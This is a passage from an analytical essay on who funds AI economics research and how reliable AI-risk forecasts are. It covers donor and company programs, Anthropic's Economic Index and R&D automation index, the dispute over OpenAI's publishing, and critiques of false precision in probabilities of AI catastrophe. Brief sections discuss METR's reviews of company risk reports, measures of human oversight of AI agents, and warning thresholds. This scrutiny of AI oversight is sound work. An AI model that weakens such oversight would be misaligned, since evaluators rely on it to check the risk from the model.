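The studies do not all share the donors' expectations. Benjamin Jones, who had reviewed Davidson's report, argued that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would limit innovation even with unlimited machine intelligence. Agrawal and colleagues call bottlenecks a recurring theme of the volume. Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig developed the point about central planning. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton found that a monopolistic AI industry could leave countries that import AI worse off even if AI raised their productivity.

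The chapter closest to the donors' concerns is by Charles Jones, who calculated how much society should spend on reducing existential risk from AI. He starts from the value economists place on a small reduction in the risk of death. American agencies use figures of somewhat over $10 million per life, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of dying is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. Removing a tenth of that risk would be worth about $10,000 per person.

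Jones concluded that the best level of spending is probably more than 1 percent of output a year, with a baseline estimate of about 16 percent. One percent of American output is roughly $300 billion, nearly 300 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026. Like the donors' own estimates, the calculation depends on a guess about how much risk a given program would remove. Still, it gave donors an argument from a leading growth economist, presented at an event they do not appear to have paid for.

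### Who paid

NBER credits Microsoft and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a long-standing funder of science and economics, with supporting the 2025 workshop. Both also support NBER's wider program on digital economics and AI, which began with Sloan money. Neither is an AI risk donor, and Microsoft has a large commercial interest in AI. Brynjolfsson has disclosed to NBER that companies, governments and nonprofits provide part of his Stanford lab's funding.

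The AI risk donors' contributions were smaller and mostly earlier. They include the Stanford workshop, Trammell's course and the Future of Life Institute's grant to Korinek. Longterm Wiki's *Gift in support of Erik Brynjolfsson’s work at Stanford* records a larger gift of $400,000 from Jaan Tallinn in 2024, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If that record is right, the gift doubles the earlier total for university economists.

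Korinek launched the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative at the University of Virginia in August 2025, a month before the NBER workshop. When he told Sablik why economists had begun to take the subject seriously, he partly credited institutions like the NBER for being willing to "normalize the discourse" and did not mention donors. The rapid improvement of AI probably mattered more than either institutions or donors. Korinek said that a chatbot demonstration in September 2022 made him realize that powerful general systems would come much sooner than he had expected.

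The donors therefore joined an existing economics of AI, but they can reasonably claim to have started one part of it, the economic study of explosive growth and human extinction. They paid people to work on these topics when a young academic had little to gain by doing so, and several of those people later helped build the mainstream field. They also supplied some of the field's data. Korinek's summary for NBER, for example, relies on Epoch's estimate of algorithmic progress.

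By late 2025, people from both circles were contributing to projects that other funders backed. Project Liberty Institute's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"* (2025) announced 21 essays on transformative AI, supported by the institute and Stanford. The contributors included Stiglitz, Neil Thompson and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did much to establish existential risk as an academic subject.

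Effective altruists are unsure whether the larger field serves their purpose. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* (2026), an essay on an effective altruism forum, warns that the policy relevance of this research varies and tells economists to ask which risk their work addresses and how. Korinek told Sablik that he would probably not have much impact on some of the worst existential scenarios, and that he concentrates on those where economic analysis can help.

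### The Olin Foundation and American judges

Researchers have measured how field-building money affects conclusions much better in the case of law and economics, the economic analysis of legal rules. The John M. Olin Foundation, funded by a chemicals and ammunition fortune, spent tens of millions of dollars to establish the field in American universities before closing in 2005. James Piereson, who ran the foundation, later said he had seen the subject as a way into the law schools and that economic analysis tends to make people more conservative.

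Olin also helped fund Henry Manne, a law professor whose institute taught economics to federal judges in intensive courses of about two weeks. Almost half of all federal judges attended between 1976 and 1999. *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu, compares each judge's decisions before and after the course, using published appeals court opinions and about a million criminal sentences.

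After attending the institute, judges used more economic language and reached more conservative decisions in economic cases. They also ruled against regulators more often, enforced antitrust law less strictly and imposed harsher criminal sentences. The comparison is fairly convincing because the institute admitted judges from all political backgrounds on a first-come, first-served basis. It can't show whether other kinds of economics courses would have had the same effect as Manne's.

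Trammell's course was about as long as Manne's, but the two funders differed in their aims as well as in how much they gave. Olin's leaders expected economics to favor their politics, whereas Open Philanthropy had asked sceptics to criticize its growth research, and Trammell taught the sceptics' papers. The Olin case is still a reason for caution, because teaching judges to see cases in terms of costs and incentives apparently changed their decisions without Manne having to tell them how to rule. An economist who learns to start by assuming that machines can do all human work may likewise come to think this more likely than the evidence warrants.

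Nobody has tested this, and it would be harder to test than the effect on judges. Courts assign cases to judges and publish the outcomes, whereas Trammell's students applied to a course on a subject that already interested them. Comparing their later papers with those of other doctoral students would mostly measure that interest. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one would be a better test, but 48 students from one summer are probably too few for it.

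## AI companies as funders of AI economics

AI companies have promised far more money for economic research than AI risk donors have given university economists. Anthropic alone has committed $200 million to outside studies, about 250 times the donors' $0.8 million, which includes Tallinn's gift to Brynjolfsson's lab. The companies also have data on how people use AI, which many economists want and foundations don't have. But the companies profit if governments and customers think well of AI, so their economists study a subject in which their funder has a very large stake.

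### The programs and their budgets

Anthropic began with small grants. In June 2025 it announced its Economic Futures Program to support research, collect policy proposals and expand its data on AI use (Anthropic, 2025). It offered awards of $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 in credits for its model, Claude. It encouraged "economists with strong quantitative research backgrounds" to apply and wanted results within six months. According to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*, the company planned 20 to 50 grants, which would have cost at most $2.5 million in cash.

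The $200 million came a year later, and Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) sets five priorities for it: how employers introduce AI, retraining, income support, giving workers a financial stake in AI's growth, and public investment. Most projects will cost $5 million to $30 million, which implies about 7 to 40 in total. Anthropic will not directly fund anything below $1 million, partly because it had found many small grants hard to manage.

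Much of this money will probably go to experiment participants. A pilot that paid 500 people $20,000 a year for three years would cost $30 million, not counting analysis. The fund favors large randomized trials, the method GiveWell relied on for bed nets. It is also interested in some questions that sociologists study, such as whether AI tools work better when workers help design them, and how a guaranteed income affects family stability and civic participation. But an ethnographer would struggle to spend $1 million, and the fund does not accept applications from individuals.

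The other companies' programs are smaller or have no published budget. Google's *AI and economy researchers* lists eight scholars, who each receive $100,000 in unrestricted funding, computing resources and early access to new models. The cash totals $800,000, almost exactly what AI risk donors gave university economists.

OpenAI has three part-time economists in residence and three doctoral students as visiting researchers. It also supports 14 outside projects through its Economic Research Exchange, but it does not say how much each receives. Turkmenistan Live's *OpenAI направит $250 млн на исследование влияния ИИ на экономику* (2026) reported that OpenAI would spend $250 million on research into AI's economic effects. That would exceed Anthropic's fund, but the figure is unconfirmed.

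Microsoft, which also helps fund NBER's work on AI, appoints fellows at its AI Economy Institute. *Introducing our newest AIEI Cohort!* describes the third group of fellows. One is modeling how chip and energy shortages limit the spread of AI. Others are studying auditors' wages after spreadsheets arrived, or how workers could have a say in the use of AI.

The table compares these programs with the donors' grants. A dash marks an amount that is unconfirmed.

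| Funder | Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 awards | Academic economists, data scientists and doctoral students | Up to $2.5 million planned |
| Anthropic, 2026 fund | Universities, institutes and nonprofits | $200 million |
| Google | Eight scholars | $800,000 |
| OpenAI | Economists in residence and 14 outside projects | — |
| Microsoft | Institute fellows | — |
| AI risk donors | University economists | $0.8 million |
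| AI risk donors, through 2025 | Thompson's lab, Epoch and the Forecasting Research Institute | $51.5 million |

Companies also hire economists. Korinek, whose research the Future of Life Institute had supported, has served on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, a group of outside economists, according to the University of Richmond's *More About Anton Korinek*. By June 2026 Anthropic had appointed him to its research team, OpenAI had hired Ronnie Chatterji of Duke University as chief economist, and Google DeepMind had hired Alex Imas of the University of Chicago. Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026) reports that senior researchers at AI companies can earn up to $925,000 a year, which is more than the donors gave university economists in total.

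### How the Economic Index turns conversations into data

Anthropic has published its Economic Index since February 2025. To produce it, the company samples conversations with Claude, removes identifying details, and has Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each one. Anthropic (2026) describes this method in the January edition.

Suppose a purchasing manager asks Claude to translate an email from a German supplier into English. The classification software would record the task as translation and link it to translators, the occupation that usually does it. It would class the conversation as work rather than personal use or coursework, and as automation because the manager handed over the task. If she had written her own translation and asked for feedback, it would count as augmentation, meaning that Claude helped her do the work.

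Adding up millions of such labels would show which tasks people bring to Claude and how far they delegate them. According to Anthropic, the January edition identified over 3,000 distinct work tasks, and the ten most common made up 24 percent of conversations. The company also calculates "observed exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude.

Observed exposure is useful to growth economists. Acemoglu's estimate started with researchers' judgments in 2023 about which tasks AI could affect, and observed exposure could replace those judgments with evidence of use. But his formula also needs the cost saving on each task and the task's share of output, which transcripts don't contain.

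In the first edition of Anthropic's index, 57 percent of Claude use was augmentation and 43 percent was automation. Computing and mathematical work made up 37.2 percent of queries, but Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) noted that this might only reflect Claude's popularity with programmers.

The latest edition, published by Anthropic (2026) in June, also classifies what each conversation produces. Explanations were the most common output, at 17 percent, followed by documents and reports at 15 percent. Work conversations linked to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as much computation and had about 1.5 times as many user turns as those linked to the worst-paid third. Anthropic reads this as a sign that AI is assisting people in the most valuable work rather than displacing them.

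When people wrote a blog post in a chat window, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for longer independent work, the median session that produced a blog post had one human prompt. If professionals move from chat windows to such tools, the extra turns that the company found reassuring could disappear.

The June edition also included a survey of about 9,700 users, whose answers Anthropic linked to their usage. Nearly 6 in 10 expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year. People who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects, but Anthropic could not rule out that people already enthusiastic about AI delegate more. The respondents were also far from typical workers. About 30 percent had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of American workers, and only 12 percent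 were women.

### What usage data cannot show

The purchasing manager's email illustrates the main gap. The index would assign her conversation to translators, because Anthropic cannot conclusively identify what its users do for a living. The transcript would not show whether her company used to pay an agency for translations, in which case the agency has lost work, or whether she used to work through the German herself, in which case nobody has.

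The index also reports mostly shares, so a reader can't tell from it how much work AI is doing in total. For example, the share of conversations about translation could fall even if the number of them doubled.

Time saved does not necessarily become output either. In interviews that Anthropic's economists conducted at 58 American companies, one manager complained that staff spent the ten hours a week they saved on walking their dogs. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that two-thirds of those companies were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, although only two had eliminated a job outright and dismissed someone. Chat logs don't record jobs that companies never advertise, so Anthropic used interviews, a standard tool of sociology, to find what its enormous dataset had missed. All 58 companies were Anthropic customers and the sample was not random,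 so the interviews can show that some companies hire less because of AI, but not how common this is.

Anthropic accepts in the June edition that AI's effects will show up in employment and productivity figures as much as in Anthropic's own logs. Economists with access to payroll or tax records can study those effects without a company's permission.

### An index of AI's part in AI research

Company data is much harder to replace in studies of how much AI speeds up its own development. Outsiders can survey employers about hiring, but only an AI company can see how its researchers work. Davidson's takeoff model depends on the share of AI research that AI can automate, and the rerun of that model relied on a guess of 2.5 percent for late 2024.

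In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated a similar quantity. It also reported measures of how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its compute. The R&D Automation Index rates work on a six-level scale developed by the donor-funded group Epoch, which runs from work in which AI plays no part to work that AI does without people. At the second-highest level, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

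Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI either led or collaborated with people on over 90 percent of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figures come from an index Anthropic built from internal records, including Slack messages. The company used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

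A modeler who wanted to use the 26 percent would have to convert it into a speed. The bottleneck formula that Jones and Tonetti use shows roughly how hard this is. If AI did 26 percent of research, measured by cost, infinitely fast and everything else stayed the same, research output would rise by 14 percent at their elasticity of 0.3 and by 60 percent at the 0.61 that Tadepalli uses for AI research. Both results are crude, since AI also helps with the other 74 percent and is not infinitely fast at any of it. A donor cannot tell from the index alone which is closer to the truth.

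Other company figures have the same limitation. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents that employees direct interactively worked six times as many hours as those employees by August, but agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for someone to respond. This looks much like the bottleneck that sceptical economists predicted, in which human attention is the scarce input.

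Researchers also disagree about how much a more productive staff would speed up AI progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace would take gains in staff productivity about ten times larger than it has observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this very doubtful and guesses that staff working at about 5 times normal speed would be enough. If the observed gain is about fourfold, Anthropic's estimate implies that staff would need to be about 40 times as productive. A forecaster who accepted Redwood's estimate instead would think a doubling was very close.

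Outside checks have been mixed. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size and question framing, and warned that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A company in this position has to measure a quantity, set a warning threshold for it, and decide whether it has reached that threshold.

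### Data, questions and the right to publish

An economist who works with company data depends on the company's decisions about which records to release and how to classify them. For privacy reasons, outsiders usually cannot go back to the original conversations and reclassify them. If Anthropic's software mislabeled translation as editing, an outside economist would have no easy way to find out.

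Companies also choose which questions to fund. In its first call for research, Anthropic asked "What regulatory reforms would unleash AI's potential for economic growth?", which presupposes that some regulation is in the way. In its five priorities for 2026, the company is more open to ideas that might cost it money, including taxes on compute and public ownership stakes, but none of the five is about competition between AI companies or whether they should automate work more slowly. Companies do sometimes pay for research into their own industry's market power. Two of Microsoft's fellows, for example, are studying competition and lock-in among companies that sell access to AI models. Donors could still fund the questions that companies have the least reason to ask.

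The right to publish matters most when a finding is unwelcome. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's study of how far AI had accelerated the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could "accelerate other AI developers." This is a reasonable commercial concern and may be a reasonable safety concern too. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose whether any depended on the removed information. An academic economist with less bargaining power might not get such terms.

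### The dispute over OpenAI's economists

OpenAI's economists once belonged to a team that was preparing for very capable AI. The company disbanded that team in October 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that another part of the company then took over the economists' work.

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. WIRED cited four people close to the situation, and OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the economic research team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). At least two employees had reportedly left over the issue. One was Tom Cunningham, who wrote in a farewell message that the team faced a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves,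 Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

Cunningham then joined METR (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*) and led the study of recursive self-improvement that called for more data from AI companies.

*OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, Briefly's short summary of the WIRED article, gives a fuller version of the company's answer. OpenAI pointed to its new chief economist and its wider research on AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had urged the company to act as a responsible leader and take responsibility for outcomes. This may be a good reason to study solutions as well as problems, but it doesn't address the main allegation, because a team can study more subjects and still hold back unwelcome findings.

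OpenAI's later publications are consistent with either account. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which OpenAI filed under "Global Affairs", covers 921 occupations and argues that AI can be able to do an occupation's tasks without its jobs vanishing. *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. The first argument is standard labor economics, and the second finding may well be correct. But a company can mislead with accurate studies if it publishes only the encouraging ones. A public register of the projects its economists start would let outsiders see which were never published, as drug trial registers do.

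Anthropic has published gloomier results in *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, which presents Korinek and colleagues' model of the American economy in 2030. In the model, unemployment stays within its historical range if AI roughly doubles the normal growth rate. In the most extreme scenario, 17.9 percent of white-collar workers are unemployed and workers' share of national income falls from about 60 percent to 45.2 percent, according to The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026).

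Publishing these figures is some evidence that Anthropic's economists can deliver bad news, but it is not strong evidence of independence, because a forecast of mass unemployment also implies that the company's product is extraordinarily powerful. Acemoglu told MIT Technology Review he hoped that AI companies did not want economists only to promote their views or amplify the hype. That concern points to a possible bias toward overstating AI's effects, while the complaint about OpenAI was that it played down harm. Growth models could inherit both biases, since some company studies might overstate what AI can do and others might understate its harm to workers.

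### The case for company-funded research

The best defense of these programs is that much of the evidence does not exist anywhere else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. The criticisms from METR and Redwood indirectly support the point, because both concerned claims based on internal Anthropic data that outsiders could not have collected. Anthropic also publishes Economic Index data for anyone to analyze, and plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

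Google's scholars can spend their $100,000 however they like, which gives the company less control than a contract for a particular study would. But Google can stop offering early access to new models, so an economist whose next paper depends on that access has a reason to be careful not to displease the company, even if nobody asks her to be.

Taking support from several companies reduces that pressure somewhat by making researchers less dependent on any one of them. Avinash Collis and Daniel Björkegren are on both Google's and OpenAI's lists, and Brian Jabarian is on Google's and Microsoft's. But all these funders share an interest in how the public and governments see AI.

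## The charge of false precision

Donors who pay for growth models and forecasts want numbers they can act on, and critics reply that many of those numbers are guesses with a decimal point. False precision means stating a quantity more exactly than the evidence behind it allows. If the charge is right, a funder who prefers an economist's dated estimate to an ethnographer's account gains less than it seems. The argument has four premises:

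1. The inputs are guesses, because nobody has observed the quantities that matter.
2. No reference class fits, because there are no similar past cases to count.
3. The result of a calculation is no more certain than the guesses that went into it.
4. Readers trust the result more than they would trust the guesses.

The first three premises pose problems for any attempt to plan for an unfamiliar future, with or without numbers, and only the fourth is an objection to using numbers.

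### Guesses about what nobody has observed

A forecaster can justify a probability by counting past cases, by reasoning from a trusted theory, or by appealing to judgment. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out that the first two methods work for asteroid impacts but not for AI. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can use the relationship between an asteroid's size and its frequency to estimate the rate of large impacts that nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates based on the brain's computing power, like Cotra's, far more tenuous than the asteroid calculation, and add that such estimates don't address whether people would lose control of AI.

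That leaves judgment, and judgments differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on a chart. The participants gave these estimates after months of trying to persuade one another, and their written explanations struck Narayanan and Kapoor as mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

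Surveying more experts may only hide where a prediction came from. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini 2025), a historical study of long-run technological prediction, examines the surveys that Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* (2014) to argue that human-level AI was likely by mid-century. Only 31 percent of the people invited to the more recent survey answered, and about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. Many respondents had probably absorbed older ideas about ever-accelerating technology, and the survey gave those ideas "an air of scientific credibility."

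The usual reply is that words such as "probably" hide guesses too, as Coefficient Giving said when explaining why it had a forecasting fund. The same reply applies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader commented under their essay that if forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident of that conclusion either.

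The reader has a point, so the first premise gives a donor no reason to prefer words to numbers, though it may be a reason to pay less for the numbers. If a quantity remains a guess however much work goes into it, a grantmaker's afternoon estimate might serve as well as a figure from a three-year study.

### The missing reference class

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal compares AI with terrorism. Past attacks have killed enough people for researchers to fit a trend. AI has killed too few, and any trend would describe today's systems instead of the future ones that people fear.

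Some forecasters have used the whole history of technology as their reference class, with poor results. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams, writing in the 1900s, extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and concluded that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Theodore Modis, a critic of such predictions, did no better when he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72 percent. About 92 percent of Americans now use the internet, and the share is still rising. Modis had presented his figure as notional, but a forecaster who assumes beforehand that history follows an exponential or an S-curve has already largely determined the forecast. Davidson and Benjamin Jones had a milder version of this dispute over how to interpret the rise in growth since ancient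 times.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a good track record is little evidence that a forecaster can judge rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 percent, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. To be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster would score better, a judge would need about a hundred million predictions from each under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. The first rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high.

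Publishing a range does not help much here, since a forecaster without comparable cases doesn't know how wide to make it. But the criticism applies to only part of the donors' forecasting money, because most of it went to other kinds of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting AI milestones, such as test scores, where people can demonstrate skill, and they would welcome more forecasts of economic effects, such as changes in the labor market. Epoch's trend data and many of the questions put to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are of these kinds.

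Human extinction has no precedent, and nobody would be left to check a forecast of it if it happened. The institute's $10.08 million grant paid partly for estimates of existential risk. Forecasts of explosive growth fall between these estimates and forecasts of ordinary events. The world economy has never grown by 30 percent in a year, so past growth is a weak guide to whether it will, but growth that fast would show up in the statistics.

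### What calculation does to a guess

Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to be true, and a forecaster thinks each has a probability between 50 and 90 percent. The product is 1.6 percent if all six are 50 percent, and 53 percent if all six are 90 percent. In his report on power-seeking AI for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, ranging from 40 to 95 percent, and got about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

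The range from 1.6 to 53 percent exaggerates the problem a little, because the forecaster would have to be wrong in the same direction six times to reach either end of it. If every value between 0.5 and 0.9 were equally likely and the errors were independent, the product would fall between roughly 5 and 21 percent about nine times in ten. But the errors are probably not independent, because someone who overestimates how capable AI will become is likely to overestimate several of the six. That widens the range again.

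The uncertainty also affects which single figure makes sense as the headline. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates estimated the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI using inputs that could vary over several orders of magnitude. A few combinations of high inputs can pull up the average, so Bates argued that "means are misleading." The essay's best estimate was about 1.6 percent (it matches the figure above only by coincidence), and Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent.

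With the returns to research, *r*, a modest error in one input can reverse the prediction. Cunningham and colleagues got an *r* of 1 by assuming that research effort had tripled each year, as software efficiency had. The same method gives:

- *r* = log(3) / log(2.5) ≈ 1.2 if research effort grew 2.5-fold a year
- *r* = log(3) / log(4) ≈ 0.8 if it grew fourfold

Under the earlier assumptions, ten doublings of efficiency take about six years in the first case and 25 in the second. The same model therefore predicts either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on a growth rate that outsiders can only estimate from how many staff and chips companies have.

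Fisher and Severini describe the same three futures in words. Growth leads to a singularity if innovations come faster than bottlenecks, stagnates if bottlenecks come faster, and stays steady if the two keep pace. They say people choose among these futures based on beliefs about history that science can't prove. This seems too pessimistic about AI research, since better data from the companies would narrow the range for *r* even if it couldn't settle what happens over a century.

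The *AI 2027* timeline model extended METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. One version assumed that each doubling of that length would take 10 percent less time than the last. In a June 2025 critique, Titotal objected that this assumption had little evidence behind it and largely determined the model's forecast.

The arithmetic bears out the objection. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and the forecaster wants to know when AI will be able to do a month of human work:

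| Length of task AI can do at the start | Wait if doublings speed up by 10 percent | Wait if doublings stay at 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 28 months | 42 months |
| 1 second | 39 months | 86 months |

On the accelerating curve, a 900-fold error about what AI can do today delays the forecast date by only 11 months, and AI can do tasks of any length within 45 months whatever the starting point. METR's data therefore contributes little to that date.

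Titotal also found that a graph the forecasters had circulated did not come from their actual model. Lifland accepted several criticisms and revised the model, but defended the idea that progress would accelerate.

The episode supports the reply that explicit numbers can be criticized. The critic could test the curve because the forecasters had published their code, whereas nobody could have found such an error in the prose scenario. Even the field's critics accept part of this principle. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021), a long attack on the field's methods, while working at Oxford and Cambridge institutes with close ties to AI risk donors. The paper says that readers can more easily reject a researcher's moral assumptions when the researcher states them openly. But somebody has to check the numbers, and for *AI 2027* an unpaid blogger did so months after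 the scenario had become famous.

Ranges and sensitivity tests, which show how far a result moves when one input changes, are a better answer to the third premise. Davidson's takeoff report has both. But Beard and colleagues (2020) reviewed how researchers estimate existential risk and found that many still relied on badly made estimates when better methods were available.

A range can also be so wide that it only confirms what a funder already suspected. Forethought's range for *r* doesn't overstate precision, and it can keep a donor from betting everything on one outcome, but it doesn't help the donor choose between preparing for an emergency and preparing for a slow transition.

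### Why people trust the number

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that institutions adopt strict quantitative rules mainly when outsiders can challenge them. His best-known example is the United States Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defenses. A 1936 law required the benefits of its flood projects to exceed their costs, and railroads, power companies and rival agencies disputed its figures. In response, the Corps developed increasingly standardized cost-benefit analysis. French state engineers could also calculate, but they had more prestige and faced less opposition, which gave them more freedom to use their judgment. Victorian actuaries in Britain, also confident of their standing, told Parliament that no formula could replace an actuary's discretion.

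Porter's account fits AI risk donors only partly. Good Ventures spends one couple's money and has no legislature to satisfy. But its grantmakers had to defend an unusual cause to sceptical academics and other donors, and the groups they fund have to persuade governments. A figure with a published method is easier to defend to those audiences than an expert's judgment, as it was for the Corps of Engineers.

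The economist Charles Manski has studied what such pressure does to research. His *Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (2011) criticizes economists for expressing certainty about predictions that rest on "critical unsupported assumptions or leaps of logic." He uses the term "dueling certitudes" for cases where opponents in a policy debate each do this and contradict each other. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.05 percent a year and GATE's forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 look like an example when newspapers report only the two figures, although neither paper presents its figure as certain.

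*The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) collects the excuses economists give for leaving uncertainty out of their estimates. A colleague told Manski that clients need a single number, not a range. A former director of the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what new laws will cost, expected Congress to be very unhappy if the office included uncertainty in its official predictions. In 2010 the office and a congressional tax committee predicted that President Obama's health care reform would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and the press largely reported the figure as fact. An economist who studied similar predictions about taxes thought analysts could often honestly have reported half or twice the figure they gave.

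Manski wants the Congressional Budget Office to publish a low and a high estimate, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles. His work gives little support to anyone who would like to replace numbers with descriptions. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, he complained that researchers had acknowledged the uncertainties about the pandemic in words but had not measured them well. He would presumably want AI forecasts to include more numbers, giving the range as well as the central estimate.

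Some evidence for the fourth premise comes from the AI debate itself. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. Cremer and Kemp doubt that his method justifies the scientific credibility ordinary readers attach to a number. They also report that journalists repeatedly described his figure as the chance of extinction, although it also covers disasters that people would survive. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk from AI at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor say this baffled experts, and they would reserve the word "optimist" for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

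Explicit numbers don't prevent misreadings like these, and published ranges only partly prevent them. Davidson's readers can look up his range of ten months to 12 years, but "about three years" is much easier to repeat. It is less clear that audiences insist on a single figure. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, by staff of the European Food Safety Authority, reports that many officials and members of the public want to know about uncertainty, and that the evidence is mixed on whether hearing about it lowers their trust. Manski found little support for the claim that people in general can't cope with uncertainty.

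Another suggestion is to stop asking for a single probability, because it leaves out both the evidence for an outcome and the highest probability anyone could justify. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses the example of a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side certainly has one. A reasonable probability is 1/3, the share of stars among the visible sides. The most anyone could justify is 4/6, since all three hidden sides might have stars.

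In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25 percent, while a sceptical group put it at 0.1 percent. Lohn shows that the two groups could have equal evidence for a catastrophe and differ only in how much evidence they think they have against it. He recommends asking experts to rate the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately. His employer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, began with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, so the donors have indirectly supported one of the more constructive versions of the charge.

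Lohn's method also requires guesses, as he acknowledges. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent sure of a catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence counts as ignorance, the combined evidence for a catastrophe comes to 32 percent. If it counts as confidence that no catastrophe will happen, one common rule gives about 4 percent. An analyst who has only the two original probabilities can't tell which is right.

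### A grant still has to be decided

A donor who accepts all four premises still has to decide what to fund, and funding nothing is also a bet. That decision may depend less on the total risk, the figure people argue about most, than on whether the program works. The invented $100 million program beat bed nets if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by about three in a million. If the total risk is 1.6 percent, the program has to remove about one part in 5,000 of it. If the total risk is 53 percent, one part in 180,000 is enough. A grantmaker who thinks the program would remove a thousandth of the risk should prefer it to nets in both cases, and one who thinks it would achieve nothing should reject it in both.

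Choices about timing are more sensitive to the forecast. Which of the two grants described earlier was better, preparing governments or training students, depended on whether the probability of early arrival was above 29 percent. Misplaced confidence in one forecast could therefore send the money to the wrong grant.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, a group that seems to include foundations choosing grants. They object to governments limiting people's freedom on the basis of numbers that reasonable people can reject, for example by restricting the release of open AI models. But AI risk donors also fund work meant to influence governments, so a figure that is good enough for choosing a grant can end up in an argument for a law.

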